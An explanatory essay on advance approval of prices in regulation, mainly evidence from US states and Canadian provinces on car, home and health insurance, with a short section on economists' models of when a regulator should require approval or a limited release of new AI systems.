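Henry and colleagues see a similar pattern in real industries. Most consumer products face little advance approval but heavy liability, while drugs go through clinical trials and rarely lead to liability. Aircraft fall in between, and Henry and colleagues describe their certification in the United States as lenient. A 2015 government audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, and two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia and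 Ethiopia. Lenient certification is consistent with the best policy in the model, but it could also result from an agency being short of engineers or too close to the manufacturer.

The law on whether approval protects a company from lawsuits is mixed too. The US Supreme Court accepted that protection for medical devices in 2008 but refused it for drugs in 2009. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) supports such protection in some cases, because courts make mistakes and the risk of a wrong verdict can keep useful products off the market. Its main example of large outside benefits is drugs, the product for which the Court refused protection.

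### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator who reviews products in advance can approve a harmful one, or can delay or refuse a good one. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, give examples of useful and misplaced caution. The United States kept out thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. It also banned the sweetener cyclamate, but evidence from elsewhere has since shown little harm from it.

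Officials tend to get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying or blocking something useful. Victims can often say what hurt them, and the approval carries an official's signature. People who would have benefited from a product that came late, or never came, usually don't know it. Frances Kelsey, the official who held up thalidomide, received a medal from President Kennedy, but an official would be unlikely to receive one for approving a good drug two months early.

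Insurance officials face a version of the same problem. Approving an increase annoys every customer who has to pay it, while the damage from refusing one may appear only later, when the insurer stops selling policies. Industry can also press officials to approve, and George Stigler and Sam Peltzman built theories of regulation around the influence of organised groups. Figueroa and colleagues argue that agencies can be too cautious for reasons unrelated to blame, because many have a legal duty to protect consumers but no duty to count what a ban costs the company.

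### A rule for when to review first

A simple rule weighs the two mistakes against each other. Review a product before release if

s × q × H > (1 − q) × (b × d + f × B) + c

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average. It multiplies the chance that the product is harmful (q) by the share of harmful products that review catches (s) and the harm such a product would do before later supervision stopped it (H). The right side is the benefit lost because of review plus the cost of the review itself (c). A good product loses its daily benefit (b) for each day of delay (d), and review wrongly refuses some share of good products (f), which loses their total benefit (B).

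In an invented example, a product has a 2% chance of being harmful, and review catches half of harmful products. A good product is worth $10 million a day and $2 billion in total. Review takes 60 days, costs $5 million and wrongly refuses 1% of good products. For a good product, delay therefore costs $600 million and wrongful refusal costs $20 million on average. Multiplying the sum by the 98% chance that the product is good gives about $608 million, or $613 million with the cost of the review. On average, review prevents 1% (half of 2%) of H, the harm from releasing a harmful product, so reviewing first is worthwhile only if H exceeds about $61 billion.

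| Change to the example | Break-even harm (H) |
|---|---|
| None | $61 billion |
| Review takes 10 days | $12 billion |
| Review takes 10 days but costs $50 million | $17 billion |
| Review catches 25% of harmful products | $123 billion |
| Review wrongly refuses 5% of good products | $69 billion |
| The product has a 10% chance of being harmful | $11 billion |

Delay makes up 96% of the cost in the original example. A government would gain by spending ten times as much on reviewers if that cut the wait to ten days. This assumes that each day of delay permanently loses a day's benefit, as it would if a better product were due to replace this one on a fixed date. If delay only postpones the benefit, it costs much less and the case for review is stronger.

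The break-even point also depends on how the deciding official weighs harm against lost benefits. An official who counted harm from an approved product five times as heavily as an equal loss of benefits would want advance review starting at about $12 billion, even with the 60-day wait. Better supervision after release reduces the need for advance review. If harm builds up steadily and regulators stop bad products in half the time, H halves, and some products that needed advance review no longer do.

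Losses have to be counted differently for insurance prices, because much of the money only moves between insurers and customers. If a department holds up a justified increase worth $10 million a year for 60 days, the insurer loses about $1.6 million and its customers keep it. Society as a whole loses only if the insurer responds in a harmful way, for example by turning customers away. An overcharge likewise moves money from customers to the insurer. Measuring the loss from delay therefore requires measuring how insurers and customers react to it.

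The rule leaves out what people learn by using a product. Some dangers appear only in use, and a long review delays both their discovery and the product's benefits. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study cases in which a regulator can learn more only by letting an activity go ahead, but reversing it later is expensive. They find that the regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reopen a decision.

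Deterrence is also missing. A company that expects a serious review may never submit its worst products, so counting only rejected products understates the effect of review. The threat of lawsuits can also lead companies to improve products before release, which lowers q without any review.

The rule is least reliable when nobody can undo the harm. It treats a 1% chance of losing $61 billion as equal to a certain loss of $610 million, but many people would pay far more than that to avoid the risk of a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that later supervision eventually stops the damage. If it can't, H has to include all the harm that follows.

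### Economists' models of AI regulation

Models of AI regulation differ on timing partly because they differ on how society learns about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes two models from 2024. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information about the risk of disaster arrives over time whether or not people use the technology, which is a reason to wait. In Gans's model, people learn about the risk by using AI, so waiting also delays learning, and faster adoption can be better as long as society can reverse it.

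Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that using a system produces information about it, but they want the regulator to limit how many people use a new system at first. In their model, the developer is more optimistic about the danger than the regulator. If the two agreed, making the developer pay for actual damage would be enough. But an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much, so the prospect of paying does too little to restrain it. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expected, but the right charge would depend on what the developer privately believed, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be worried.

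They conclude that the regulator should allow full release immediately if the expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it should permit a limited release, study the results, and then either approve general release or order the developer to withdraw the system. This policy works even when the developer couldn't afford to pay for the harm. Charging the developer for actual damage fails in that case, even if the developer and regulator agree about the risk. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model before a wider release.

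Other economists differ on the details. Gans found in 2025, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, that advance charges can produce the ideal result, but his model leaves out the private disagreement about risk that theirs includes. Koh and Sanguanmoo, also in 2025, favoured limits on use that change as evidence comes in. Guerreiro and colleagues think Europe's bans on some uses and its supervised testing schemes come close to their own policy. However, the EU does not require the most capable general-purpose models to be approved before release.

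Their case for approval depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator is right about the risk. They judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, and no developer in the model is more worried than the regulator. Figueroa and colleagues, who have AI among other technologies in mind, assume instead that the regulator is too cautious. If the expected harm is small, they would limit the regulator's budget for investigations. If the harm is moderate, they would raise fines but forbid bans without proof of harm. They would reserve ample resources, the highest fines and the power to ban a product without proof for cases where the expected harm is large.

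The regulator in that model can act only after release, so any earlier search for harm is left to the company, which must divert resources from building the product. The fines and powers that lead the regulator to good decisions also remove the company's reason to search. If the expected harm is small, discovering a problem only leads to a fine. If it is large, the discovery might prevent a ban, but the fine would take all the profit. A compulsory test before release might solve this, though the model doesn't include one.

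Some releases cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. Guerreiro and colleagues would allow such a release only if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harm. But they represent irreversibility by giving the future no weight, which also removes any reason to learn before deciding. A regulator would have more reason to watch a thousand people use a system before releasing it if the release were permanent than if the system could be recalled later.

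## Comparisons between states: prices, availability and claims

Most estimates of how prior approval affects insurance prices come from comparing states that require it with states that don't. Since the mid-1970s, these comparisons have usually found slightly lower car insurance prices under prior approval. Prices have been much lower in a few strict states, but those states also had very large residual markets.

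### Why the early and later studies disagree

By contrast, the first studies, Joskow (1973), Ippolito (1979) and Frech and Samprone (1980), tended to find that regulation raised the unit price of car insurance, according to Suponcic and Tennyson (1998) in *Rate Regulation and the Industrial Organization of Automobile Insurance*. Ippolito's result may be weaker, because Cummins and Harrington (1987), in *The Impact of Rate Regulation in U.S. Property-Liability Insurance Markets*, list it among the studies without a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance could explain the difference.

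Later studies, including Harrington (1987) and Grabowski, Viscusi and Evans (1989), found lower unit prices in regulated states. The average reduction was between 3 and 7 cents per dollar of claims, so a driver with expected claims of $600 a year would save $18 to $42. Harrington (2002) and Cummins, Phillips and Tennyson (2001) also found small effects on average prices.

The early studies used data from the late 1960s and early 1970s, when nearly all states regulated prices and the exceptions had only just stopped doing so, which left little to compare. By the late 1970s, many regulators had also switched from supporting the bureaus' prices to limiting increases. Both sets of studies could therefore be right about the years they covered.

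### Pressure from consumers, or just delay?

Prices might also be lower under prior approval simply because approval takes time. When claims are rising, insurers keep charging their old prices while they wait for permission to raise them. Cummins and Harrington tested this explanation with loss ratios for 1977 from the 15 largest insurers in each of 32 states. They divided losses, including the cost of handling claims, by premiums minus dividends to policyholders, so a higher ratio means a lower price.

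| Average loss ratio, 1977 | Prior approval | Competitive rating |
|---|---|---|
| Personal car insurance | 75.3% | 69.1% |
| Commercial car insurance | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Home insurance | 64.7% | 57.4% |
| General liability (businesses) | 50.9% | 53.2% |

They then used regression to compare the states while holding constant each insurer's size, ownership, sales method and investment income, and how far a few companies dominated the market. Personal car insurance loss ratios were still about 6 percentage points lower in file and use states than in prior approval states, and about 9 points lower in states with use and file or no filing. The second gap shrank to 7 points when they also adjusted for no-fault laws, under which drivers claim for injuries from their own insurer.

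The choice of year matters because the industry's loss ratio was lower in 1977 than in any other year from 1973 to 1985. If approval only caused delay, insurers in competitive states should have passed on the good results sooner and had higher loss ratios that year. They should also have had higher loss ratios if approval protected excessive prices. Instead, loss ratios were higher in prior approval states, which fits a third explanation, that consumers pressed regulators to hold prices down. A long delay after the rapid cost increases of the mid-1970s could have produced the same result in a single year, but Harrington had already found higher loss ratios in prior approval states throughout 1976 to 1981.

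General liability insurance showed no significant difference. Cummins and Harrington suggest this was because insurers could already adjust a business's price to its own claims record, or because regulators approved these filings as a formality.

Based on the table's averages, customers paid about $1.33 per dollar of car insurance claims under prior approval and $1.45 under competitive rating. This gap of about 12 cents is wider than the usual estimate of 3 to 7 cents. It may also be less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats the 15 insurers in each state as independent, although a rise in a state's accidents or lawsuits affects all of them at once.

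### The GAO's comparison of 44 states

Congress asked the GAO to find out what had happened as more states came to rely on competition. The GAO's 1986 report compared 20 jurisdictions with competitive rating and 24 with prior approval or state-made rates, all of which had kept the same system since 1975. It studied car liability insurance, which pays other people for injuries and damage the driver causes, separately from physical damage insurance, which covers the driver's own car.

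Simple averages showed almost no difference in liability premiums, at $197 a year in competitive states and $194 in the others (in 1984 dollars). A difference appeared once the GAO ran a regression on data for 1975 to 1982. This held constant average claims, the share of driving in urban areas, and whether a state had no-fault or compulsory insurance laws. It also allowed the effect of prior approval to vary with urban driving:

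effect of prior approval on the yearly premium = $21.14 − $63.02 × urban share of driving

Prior approval raised liability premiums by about $9 in a state where 20% of driving was urban and lowered them by about $26 where 75% was. It had no net effect where about a third of driving was urban. The GAO used a similar regression for premiums per dollar of claims.

| Urban share of driving | Liability premiums in competitive states, compared with prior approval | Premiums per dollar of claims, same comparison |
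|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% lower | 4% higher |
| 49% (average) | 5% higher | 9% higher |
| 75% | 13% higher | 14% higher |

The last column probably overstates the difference. The GAO calculated it using only the part of the effect that varies with urban driving. It left out a fixed part, which pointed to higher prices under prior approval but was not statistically significant. Including the fixed part reduces the 9% to about 5%, or 7 cents per dollar of claims, and the 4% in the least urban states to roughly zero. The result is then close to other researchers' findings.

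Prior approval made less difference to physical damage cover. Among states that made car insurance compulsory, premiums were about 8% higher in competitive states than in prior-approval states, but there was no significant difference among the other states. Premiums per dollar of claims did not differ significantly in either group.

Politics may help explain the urban pattern. Jeffrey Eisenach argued in a 1984 dissertation that insurance commissioners in urban states tend to side more with consumers and are less likely to approve large rate increases.

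### Who ended up in the state plans

The GAO also asked whether lower prices made insurance harder to buy. State plans, the usual form of residual market, covered 3.96% of insured cars in prior approval states and 2.06% in competitive ones. These figures exclude four states that required insurers to accept almost every driver.

No direct count of uninsured drivers existed, so the GAO divided the number of insured vehicles by the number of licensed drivers. Where insurance was compulsory, the ratio was about 0.75 under competitive rating and 0.74 under prior approval. Where insurance was optional, the ratios were 0.72 and 0.70. So in states with compulsory insurance, prior approval seems to have affected where drivers got their insurance more than whether they had any.

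State plans may have been larger in prior approval states because insurers there turned more drivers away, because the plans' lower prices attracted more customers, or both. Liability cover from a plan cost an average of $275 a year in those states and $339 in competitive ones. The GAO could not tell how much each cause contributed. In one part of New Jersey in 1984, the state plan charged $1,269 for cover that major insurers sold for an average of $1,287, so drivers whom those insurers refused generally paid no more. In one part of Florida, a driver paid $3,890 through the plan, compared with $1,106 from the major insurers.

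Drivers who stayed out of the state plans did not always get a good price. Companies that specialised in high-risk drivers generally did more business where the plans were small. If ordinary insurers refused a driver in a competitive state, the driver might pay a specialist's higher price and still count as voluntarily insured.

Cheap state plans lost large sums. From 1977 to 1981, plans in 42 states lost an estimated $2.3 billion, nearly all of it in the ten states with the most drivers in their plans. New York let insurers recover their share of the losses through a surcharge on other customers' premiums.

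### A few strict states account for much of the effect

An average across all prior approval states can hide opposite effects. In *The Role of Collective Pricing in Auto Insurance*, a Federal Trade Commission staff report that grew out of the dissertation, Eisenach (1985) first compared prior approval states with open competition states and found no significant difference in liability premiums or claims. He then added predictions of how each state's commissioner would behave, taken from a confidential study. In this second analysis, prior approval appeared to raise premiums in some states and lower them in others. Eisenach called the measures crude and the conclusions "only suggestive", but opposite effects would explain why the simple comparison found no difference.

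Suponcic and Tennyson grouped five states where more than 20% of drivers were in the residual market throughout the 1980s: Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New Jersey, North Carolina and South Carolina. They compared this group with other states in 1989.

| Car insurance, 1989 | Competitive rating | All regulated states | Five strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $1.39 | $1.34 | $1.23 |
| Number of insurers | 108 | 97 | 83 |
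| Market share of the four largest national insurers | 44% | 39% | 28% |

The table's middle column includes the five strict states. Without them, the average unit price in regulated states was about $1.37, only 2 cents below the average in competitive states. The table leaves out California, whose voters had just approved Proposition 103. Suponcic and Tennyson found that adding California to either group changed the results significantly.

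They then used data for 1987 to 1992 and adjusted for market size, income, population and region. Ordinary regulation was associated with about four fewer insurers in a state, and strict regulation with about 30 fewer (27%). States with strict regulation also had 24% fewer national companies specialising in car insurance, which generally have lower expenses than their rivals.

Regulation may drive away efficient insurers because regulators usually judge each insurer's rate request against its own costs and a fair profit. A low-cost insurer that could earn more in another state therefore has the most to gain from moving its money there. If its customers switch to less efficient insurers, the average cost of providing insurance rises, which offsets some of the saving from tighter price control.

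However, four of the five strict states also required insurers to accept nearly every driver, though insurers could then transfer the risk to a shared pool. A large pool in one of these states could reflect this requirement as well as low prices, and insurers might have avoided the state because of either. The GAO had left these four states out of its comparison of state plans.

### The consumer advocates' case for prior approval

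The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published studies in 2008, 2013 and 2019 that favoured prior approval. The latest, *Auto Insurance Regulation* (Hunter and Heller, 2019), found that average spending on car insurance rose by 61.1% nationally between 1989 and 2015, but by 12.5% in California.

| System | Growth in spending, larger states counted more | Growth, each state counted equally |
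|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 45.0% | 63.2% |
| Use and file | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| File and use | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| Limited flex rating | 82.9% | 85.8% |
| Flex rating | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| No filing (Wyoming) | 106.3% | 106.3% |

California has about one in eight of the country's insured vehicles and explains much of the gap between the two prior approval figures. When each state counts equally, spending growth under prior approval is 63%. It rises to about 67% without California and to about 72% without both California and Hawaii, close to the 75% for use and file states. New Jersey (28.8%) and Pennsylvania (35.9%), two other large prior approval states where spending grew slowly, also contribute to the gap.

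Percentage growth also makes states that were already expensive look better. Wyoming's 106% increase, the largest in the table, came to $338 per car, almost the same as the national increase of $337. Wyoming drivers still paid less in 2015, an average of $657 compared with $889 nationally. New Jersey had one of the smallest percentage increases but the highest average spending of any state, at $1,266.

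The larger problem is that Hunter and Heller measured spending without dividing it by claims or using a regression to adjust for other differences. They looked at traffic density, thefts, repair costs, seatbelt laws and other factors and concluded that these did not undermine their result, but they did not estimate how much each factor contributed. They also classified each state by its law near the end of the period, so Massachusetts counts as a file and use state for all 26 years, even though it set maximum rates for many years.

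The claim that Americans could have saved $60 billion in 2015 assumes that every state's spending would have changed as California's did if the state had adopted similar rules. This attributes the whole difference in spending to regulation, including any part due to differences in accidents or lawsuits.

Insurers' average yearly returns were 8.0% in prior approval states and 7.2% in file and use states, so slow premium growth did not generally leave them with poor profits. This also weakens the argument that regulators achieved the savings by cutting excessive profits. If premiums grew slowly while profits stayed normal, claims or expenses must have grown slowly too. Regulation might have caused that, for example by rewarding careful driving, but a table of averages can't show whether it did.

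Hunter and Heller also report that prior approval markets were the least concentrated when larger states were given more weight. Suponcic and Tennyson likewise found lower concentration in their five strict states, even though those states had fewer insurers, because the biggest companies had smaller market shares there. Low concentration can therefore result from efficient national insurers staying away as well as from healthy competition.

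Health insurance provides more carefully adjusted evidence for approval. In *Health Affairs*, Karaca-Mandic, Fulton, Hollingshead and colleagues (2015) studied policies that people buy for themselves instead of getting through an employer. They compared states that combined prior approval with a minimum loss ratio against states with no review or only file and use. After adjustment for other differences, average yearly premiums fell from $3,526 in 2010 to $3,452 in 2013 in the first group and rose from $3,422 to $3,683 in the second.

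California cannot have produced the low figures in this case, because its officials had no power to reject health insurance prices. It could still have affected the average for the states without approval. A more serious limitation is that the first group of states had both price approval and a minimum loss ratio, which limits the share of premiums that insurers can keep for expenses and profit. That limit could restrain prices even without approval, so the study is better evidence for the two rules together than for approval alone.

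### The industry's reply and evidence from Canada

Insurers reply that holding down prices makes companies sell fewer policies, as the Insurance Research Council argued about home insurance. Insurers fund the council, so its evidence deserves careful checking. But the GAO, which insurers do not fund, had also found that state plans were larger under prior approval.

Caracciolo (2025), in *The Price of Over-Regulation*, makes a related argument about Canadian car insurance. The publisher, the C.D. Howe Institute, is a think tank that accepts donations from individuals, organisations and foundations but says it refuses any that require a particular result. The study asks how much premiums change when claims change:

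growth in premiums = adjustment rate × growth in claims

An adjustment rate of 1 means that premiums keep pace with claims. Caracciolo expected a lower rate in Ontario, Alberta and the Atlantic provinces, where insurers can make small changes after filing but need approval for large ones. The estimated rate there was 0.021 lower than in British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan, so if claims rose by 10%, premiums there would rise by about 0.2 percentage points less.

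The effect is small, and the comparison can't show that approval caused it. In the three provinces that the study calls less regulated, government-owned companies provide basic car insurance. Even under identical price rules, private insurers in Ontario and a public insurer in Manitoba could respond differently to rising claims. The data also cover 2011 to 2016 for the stricter provinces but 2006 to 2016 for the others.

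Caracciolo warns that slow price changes could force insurers to withdraw as repair costs and extreme weather increase claims. But the study did not measure withdrawals or the availability of insurance, and its data end before the recent inflation. Slow price changes also don't necessarily harm customers, as the study describes stable, predictable premiums as the purpose of price regulation.

### When cheaper insurance leads to more claims

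Price regulation can also change the number of accidents. Rate compression makes insurance cheaper for risky drivers, so some may keep a car they would otherwise have given up, decide against buying a safer one, or drive more than they would have. Some careful drivers may buy less cover.

Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, is useful for studying this effect because employers can do a lot to prevent injuries. Danzon and Harrington (2001), in *Workers' Compensation Rate Regulation*, found that claims costs grew faster where regulators had suppressed rates. Barkume and Ruser (2001), in *Deregulating Property-Casualty Insurance Pricing*, found lower premiums and fewer injuries in states that had deregulated and no longer required prior approval.

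Weiss, Tennyson and Regan (2010) found a similar pattern for car insurance in *The Effects of Regulated Premium Subsidies on Insurance Costs*, using state data from 1980 to 1998. States where regulation held down premiums had more frequent claims and higher average claims costs. It is hard to tell whether the regulation caused the higher claims, because regulators may be most tempted to refuse increases when claims are already rising fast.

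If regulation raises claims, the unit price is a misleading measure of what customers save. Suppose an insurer collects $1,000 per customer and pays $800 in claims, a unit price of $1.25 per dollar of claims. Regulation then leads to more accidents, so claims rise to $850 and the premium to $1,050. The unit price falls to about $1.24, even though customers pay $50 more and have more accidents.

The GAO's estimates for liability premiums have the same weakness. They compare states as if average claims were equal, so they leave out any increase in claims that prior approval itself causes. The simple averages are only weak evidence that prior approval raises claims. Claims for physical damage were $97 per car in prior approval states and $89 in competitive ones, but liability claims were almost the same, at $135 and $134.

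### States choose their laws, and the labels mislead

States don't adopt insurance laws at random. Cummins, Phillips and Tennyson, in research that Suponcic and Tennyson cite, found that states with more accidents, costlier claims and more young drivers were more likely to regulate car insurance prices. The insurance industry's potential political influence also affected which system a state chose and how strictly it regulated. High unit prices alone did not make regulation more likely.

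Comparisons between states can make prior approval look better or worse than it is. Suppose claims rise quickly in one state and voters demand control over premiums. If insurers had not expected the rise, the loss ratio goes up and the unit price falls, whatever the new regulator does. A researcher who compares that state with a calmer one might credit the law with a saving that came from the unexpected claims. A researcher who compares total premiums might instead conclude that the law made insurance more expensive.

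Adjusting for accidents, income and city driving accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. Suponcic and Tennyson also tried to model states' choice of law, but small changes to the model changed their results a lot, so they looked at how companies' premiums grew from year to year. Premiums grew more slowly for the large national insurers in strict states, which supports their account of why efficient companies pull back. But some other change in those states could have both kept insurers away and led regulators to be strict.

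Classifying states by the name of their law causes further errors. Cummins and Harrington found after finishing their analysis that official lists had led them to put Ohio in the wrong group. Hunter and Heller overrode the NAIC's label for Florida and classified the state as file and use. Random errors of this kind usually make the difference between two groups look smaller than it is, so a finding of no effect may be partly due to misclassification.

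Regulators in states with the same label can act very differently, even when the label is correct. One commissioner may approve nearly every request within weeks while another refuses increases for years under the same wording. Researchers can measure this difference from the filings, but most of these studies had only the label or the size of the residual market. Hunter and Heller classify California, Hawaii and Louisiana as prior approval states, yet spending on car insurance rose by 12.5% in California and 115.4% in Louisiana, and insurers earned average yearly returns of 16.6% in Hawaii and 2.6% in Louisiana.

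## Places that ended prior approval

When a place changes its law, economists can compare it before and after the change. South Carolina's roads, courts and drivers were much the same in 2000 as in 1998, so they can't explain why its number of car insurers roughly doubled, though such factors could easily explain a difference between South Carolina and Ohio.

Before-and-after comparisons can still mislead. Claims may fall for unrelated reasons, which lowers premiums under any law. Legislatures often pass several reforms together, such as looser price rules and measures against fraud, and they tend to act in a crisis, when some recovery is likely anyway. Economists can allow for national trends by subtracting the change in similar states. If premiums fall 8% in a state that ended prior approval and 6% in similar states, the reform might explain the other 2 points. But subtraction can't separate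 the effects of reforms passed together, or distinguish them from a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Much of the American evidence comes from *Deregulating Property-Liability Insurance* (2002), a book that the economist J. David Cummins edited for a joint centre of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings. Robert Litan, the centre's co-director, summarised the book's findings for Congress in Brookings' *Deregulating Auto Insurance* (2001). He favoured deregulation and called the economic case for it "overwhelming".

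### South Carolina, 1999

In the mid-1970s South Carolina made car insurance compulsory and required insurers to accept drivers. Regulators then held prices below what insurers considered adequate, and insurers passed unprofitable drivers to a shared pool. By 1992 the pool covered 42% of drivers, and by 1999 it had a cumulative deficit of $2.4 billion.

Other drivers covered the pool's losses through a "recoupment fee", which was listed separately on their bills from 1988. *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets* (Grace, 2025) argues that the visible fee turned low-risk drivers against the subsidy. The study opposes strict price regulation and was published by an insurers' trade association.

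A 1997 law, in force from 1999, let insurers change prices by up to 7% without approval. It also gave them more freedom to choose customers and phased out the subsidy to the pool. Before the reform, the state had an average of 59 car insurers, compared with almost 200 in other southeastern states. The number of insurers in the state then roughly doubled, and the pool shrank from a peak of a million customers to about 50,000. By 2004, forty new companies had almost 18% of the market.

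Premiums fell too, but Litan attributes part of the fall to lower claims. South Carolina's loss ratio was above the national figure from 1992 to 1999 and close to it after 2000. Despite the lower premiums, customers therefore went from paying less per dollar of claims than the national average to paying about the same.

The reform may have reduced claims by making risky drivers pay more. *The Impact of Rate Regulation on Claims* (Derrig and Tennyson, 2011) cites an earlier study of South Carolina's counties, in which claims costs grew faster where more drivers were in the pool. This is weak support, because insurers would also send more drivers to the pool from counties where they expected claims to rise.

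### New Jersey, 2003

New Jersey set up a pool for high-risk drivers in 1983, and the pool's deficit reached $3 billion by 1990. A state-run replacement lost another $1 billion in two years. More than 20 insurers left the state in the decade before 2003, and State Farm and AIG announced in 2001 that they would leave too.

The 2003 reform let insurers turn away more drivers and leave the state more easily, and it widened the flex rating band to 7%. Tennyson reports that the number of insurers then rose from 17 to 39. State Farm suspended its withdrawal, and by 2009 the new companies had almost 29% of the market. The state's insurance department reported that 64% of policyholders had received reductions within two years.

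The easier exit rules may have attracted some of these companies, since insurers are warier of a market they can't leave. In 1998, New Jersey also cut rates by 15%, restricted lawsuits and acted against fraud, and those measures may have caused some of the later improvement.

Litan's summary reports 67 insurers in New Jersey under strict regulation, while Tennyson reports 17. The two sources presumably count companies differently, so the doubling within Tennyson's series is better evidence than either total.

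New Jersey still requires approval for larger rate changes, and the NAIC lists it as a prior approval state. Hunter and Heller therefore treated its slow growth in spending from 1989 to 2015 as evidence for prior approval, while the insurance industry attributes the improvement after 2003 to looser regulation.

### Massachusetts tries competition twice

Massachusetts had set car insurance prices since 1927. In 1977 it let insurers file and use their own, and prices rose by an average of 14.5%. Some drivers struggled to find cover, and the insurance department received a record number of complaints. The state ordered a rollback and returned to setting prices in 1978, so new companies had little time to enter the market. For every year from 1978 to 2006, the commissioner found that competition would not work.

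The new rules also created large subsidies for some drivers. Insurers could sort drivers into only nine classes, compared with 217 in the industry's standard plan, and could not use age, gender or marital status. The state limited price differences between places and groups of drivers. In 2004, inexperienced drivers in Boston paid an average of $1,434 for compulsory cover, about $520 below the price based on their costs. Experienced drivers outside Boston paid an average of $527, about $26 above the price based on their costs.

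About half of the state's drivers were in the residual market during the 1980s, and the share peaked at 72% in 1989. It had fallen to about 5% by 2006, while the state was still setting prices. Grace attributes part of the fall to the state pushing high-risk drivers into the ordinary market, and Litan also mentions other reforms and falling claims. A large residual market can therefore shrink while price controls remain in place.

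#### Did the subsidies raise claims?

Derrig and Tennyson compared liability claims per car in Massachusetts with those in the other 49 states from 1973 to 1998. They adjusted for factors including traffic density, income, hospital costs, no-fault laws and required levels of cover. Before 1977, average claims in Massachusetts were almost the same as elsewhere. Under the subsidy rules, claims were about 29% higher than expected.

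Claims stayed close to the expected level until 1981 and rose above it from 1982. The gap began to narrow after 1992, soon after Massachusetts created an insurance fraud bureau, and had closed by 1996, when insurers began offering discounts to safer drivers. Because only Massachusetts had these rules, the comparison can't separate the effect of subsidies from other changes specific to the state. Derrig and Tennyson also acknowledge that rising costs could have prompted the subsidies.

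They therefore compared towns within the state, using claims from 1993 to 2004. In towns where the subsidy was 10 percentage points larger, injury liability costs grew about 5 points faster over two years, and the mix of insured drivers became riskier. But subsidies had no detectable effect on collision claims or claims for damage to other people's property.

If subsidies had mainly caused more crashes, those claims should have risen as well. Exaggerated injury claims explain the pattern better. In the town of Lawrence, people filed 141 injury claims for every 100 accidents in 2002, and 60 two years later, after fraud investigators had intervened.

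#### The opening of 2008

Massachusetts tried competition again in April 2008, under a system it called "managed competition". The number of car insurers had fallen from 35 in the early 1990s to 19. Nine more entered in the first year, according to a state survey summarised in Insurance Journal's *Mass. Managed Auto System Brings Competition, Lower Rates, Survey Says* (2009). The survey also found 13% fewer uninsured vehicles. Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers' *Filing for Residual Market Rates* puts the residual market at roughly 200,000 vehicles just before the reform. By 2014 it had shrunk to about 62,000.

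The effect on prices is less clear. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance, which had introduced the reform, reported that premiums fell faster afterwards. The state Attorney General's Office reported in *Automobile Insurance* (2009) that they fell more slowly. The office also quoted figures from the Division's longer study in which the pace hardly changed.

| Source of the figures | Fall in premiums before the reform | Fall around or after the reform |
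|---|---|---|
| Division's summary | 5.2% (2006 to 2007) | 8.2% (first year) |
| Attorney General | 11.7% (year to April 2008) | About 7% (first year) |
| Division's longer study | 8.2% (2006 to 2007) | 7.8% (2007 to 2008) |

Losses were already falling before the reform. Between 2004 and 2007 they dropped by 18.2% for injury liability and 16.6% for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. The Attorney General's Office estimated that the old formula would have cut prices by about 11% in 2008, and that competition therefore cost drivers well over $100 million. About 20% of drivers paid more than before.

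Insurers disputed the report (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). The Attorney General's Office had represented consumers in the old price hearings, so it was not neutral either. The office also assumed in its estimate that the state could have kept cutting prices without driving out more insurers.

*The Long-Term Effects of Rate Regulatory Reforms in Automobile Insurance Markets* (Tennyson, 2012), published by the insurer-funded Insurance Research Council, gives a more favourable assessment. It finds that after the reforms in South Carolina, New Jersey and Massachusetts, premiums fell relative to earlier trends or projections, and insurance was at least as easy to buy. The study had less than four years of evidence from Massachusetts, where state-set rates had already fallen by almost 25% in the three years before the reform (Gallagher, *New Study Says Rate Regulatory Reforms in the Massachusetts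 Automobile Marketplace*, 2012).

### The District of Columbia, 1996

In 1996, the District of Columbia replaced prior approval of car insurance prices with file and use. Since the 1980s, its regulator had refused price increases she considered too high, and companies that served riskier drivers had left. At one point, as many as one in four insured drivers were in the residual market.

*Insurance deregulation and the public interest* (Mirel, 2000) reports that residual market policies then fell from 13,395 in 1997 to 2,120 in 1999, and that average premiums fell by 5.5% between 1996 and mid-1999. Mirel was the District's insurance commissioner and supported the change, but the insurance department had opposed it in 1996 because it feared prices would soar.

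Insurers also changed their prices more often. They made one filing in the last quarter of 1996, 12 in 1997 and 20 in 1999. Most filings after the reform were for decreases, some as large as 15%. This fits Tennyson's argument that insurers adjust prices less often if they doubt a regulator will allow later changes.

The fall in premiums is weaker evidence than the fall in residual market policies. Claims costs fell in other places during the 1990s, and Mirel does not compare the District's premiums with premiums elsewhere. But a slow national decline in claims would not normally shrink a residual market by 84% in two years, and the companies that returned were the same kind that had left.

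### Illinois without advance review

Illinois has not required approval of car or home insurance prices since the 1970s. In the volume edited by Cummins, Stephen D'Arcy found that car premiums there were in line with claims and changed more often and in smaller steps than in regulated states. Drivers could choose from 129 insurers. The residual market made up less than 1% of the total market, and Grace puts its share between 0.02% and 0.23%.

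In *Impact of rate regulation on the personal auto insurance market*, a report for an association of insurers, Brinkmann, Watkins and Webb (2024) found that average liability premiums in Illinois were 20% below the national average in 2020. This comparison makes Illinois look cheaper than it was, because 22 states had lower premiums. Its loss ratio over ten years was close to the middle of the range, so there is no sign of unusually high profits.

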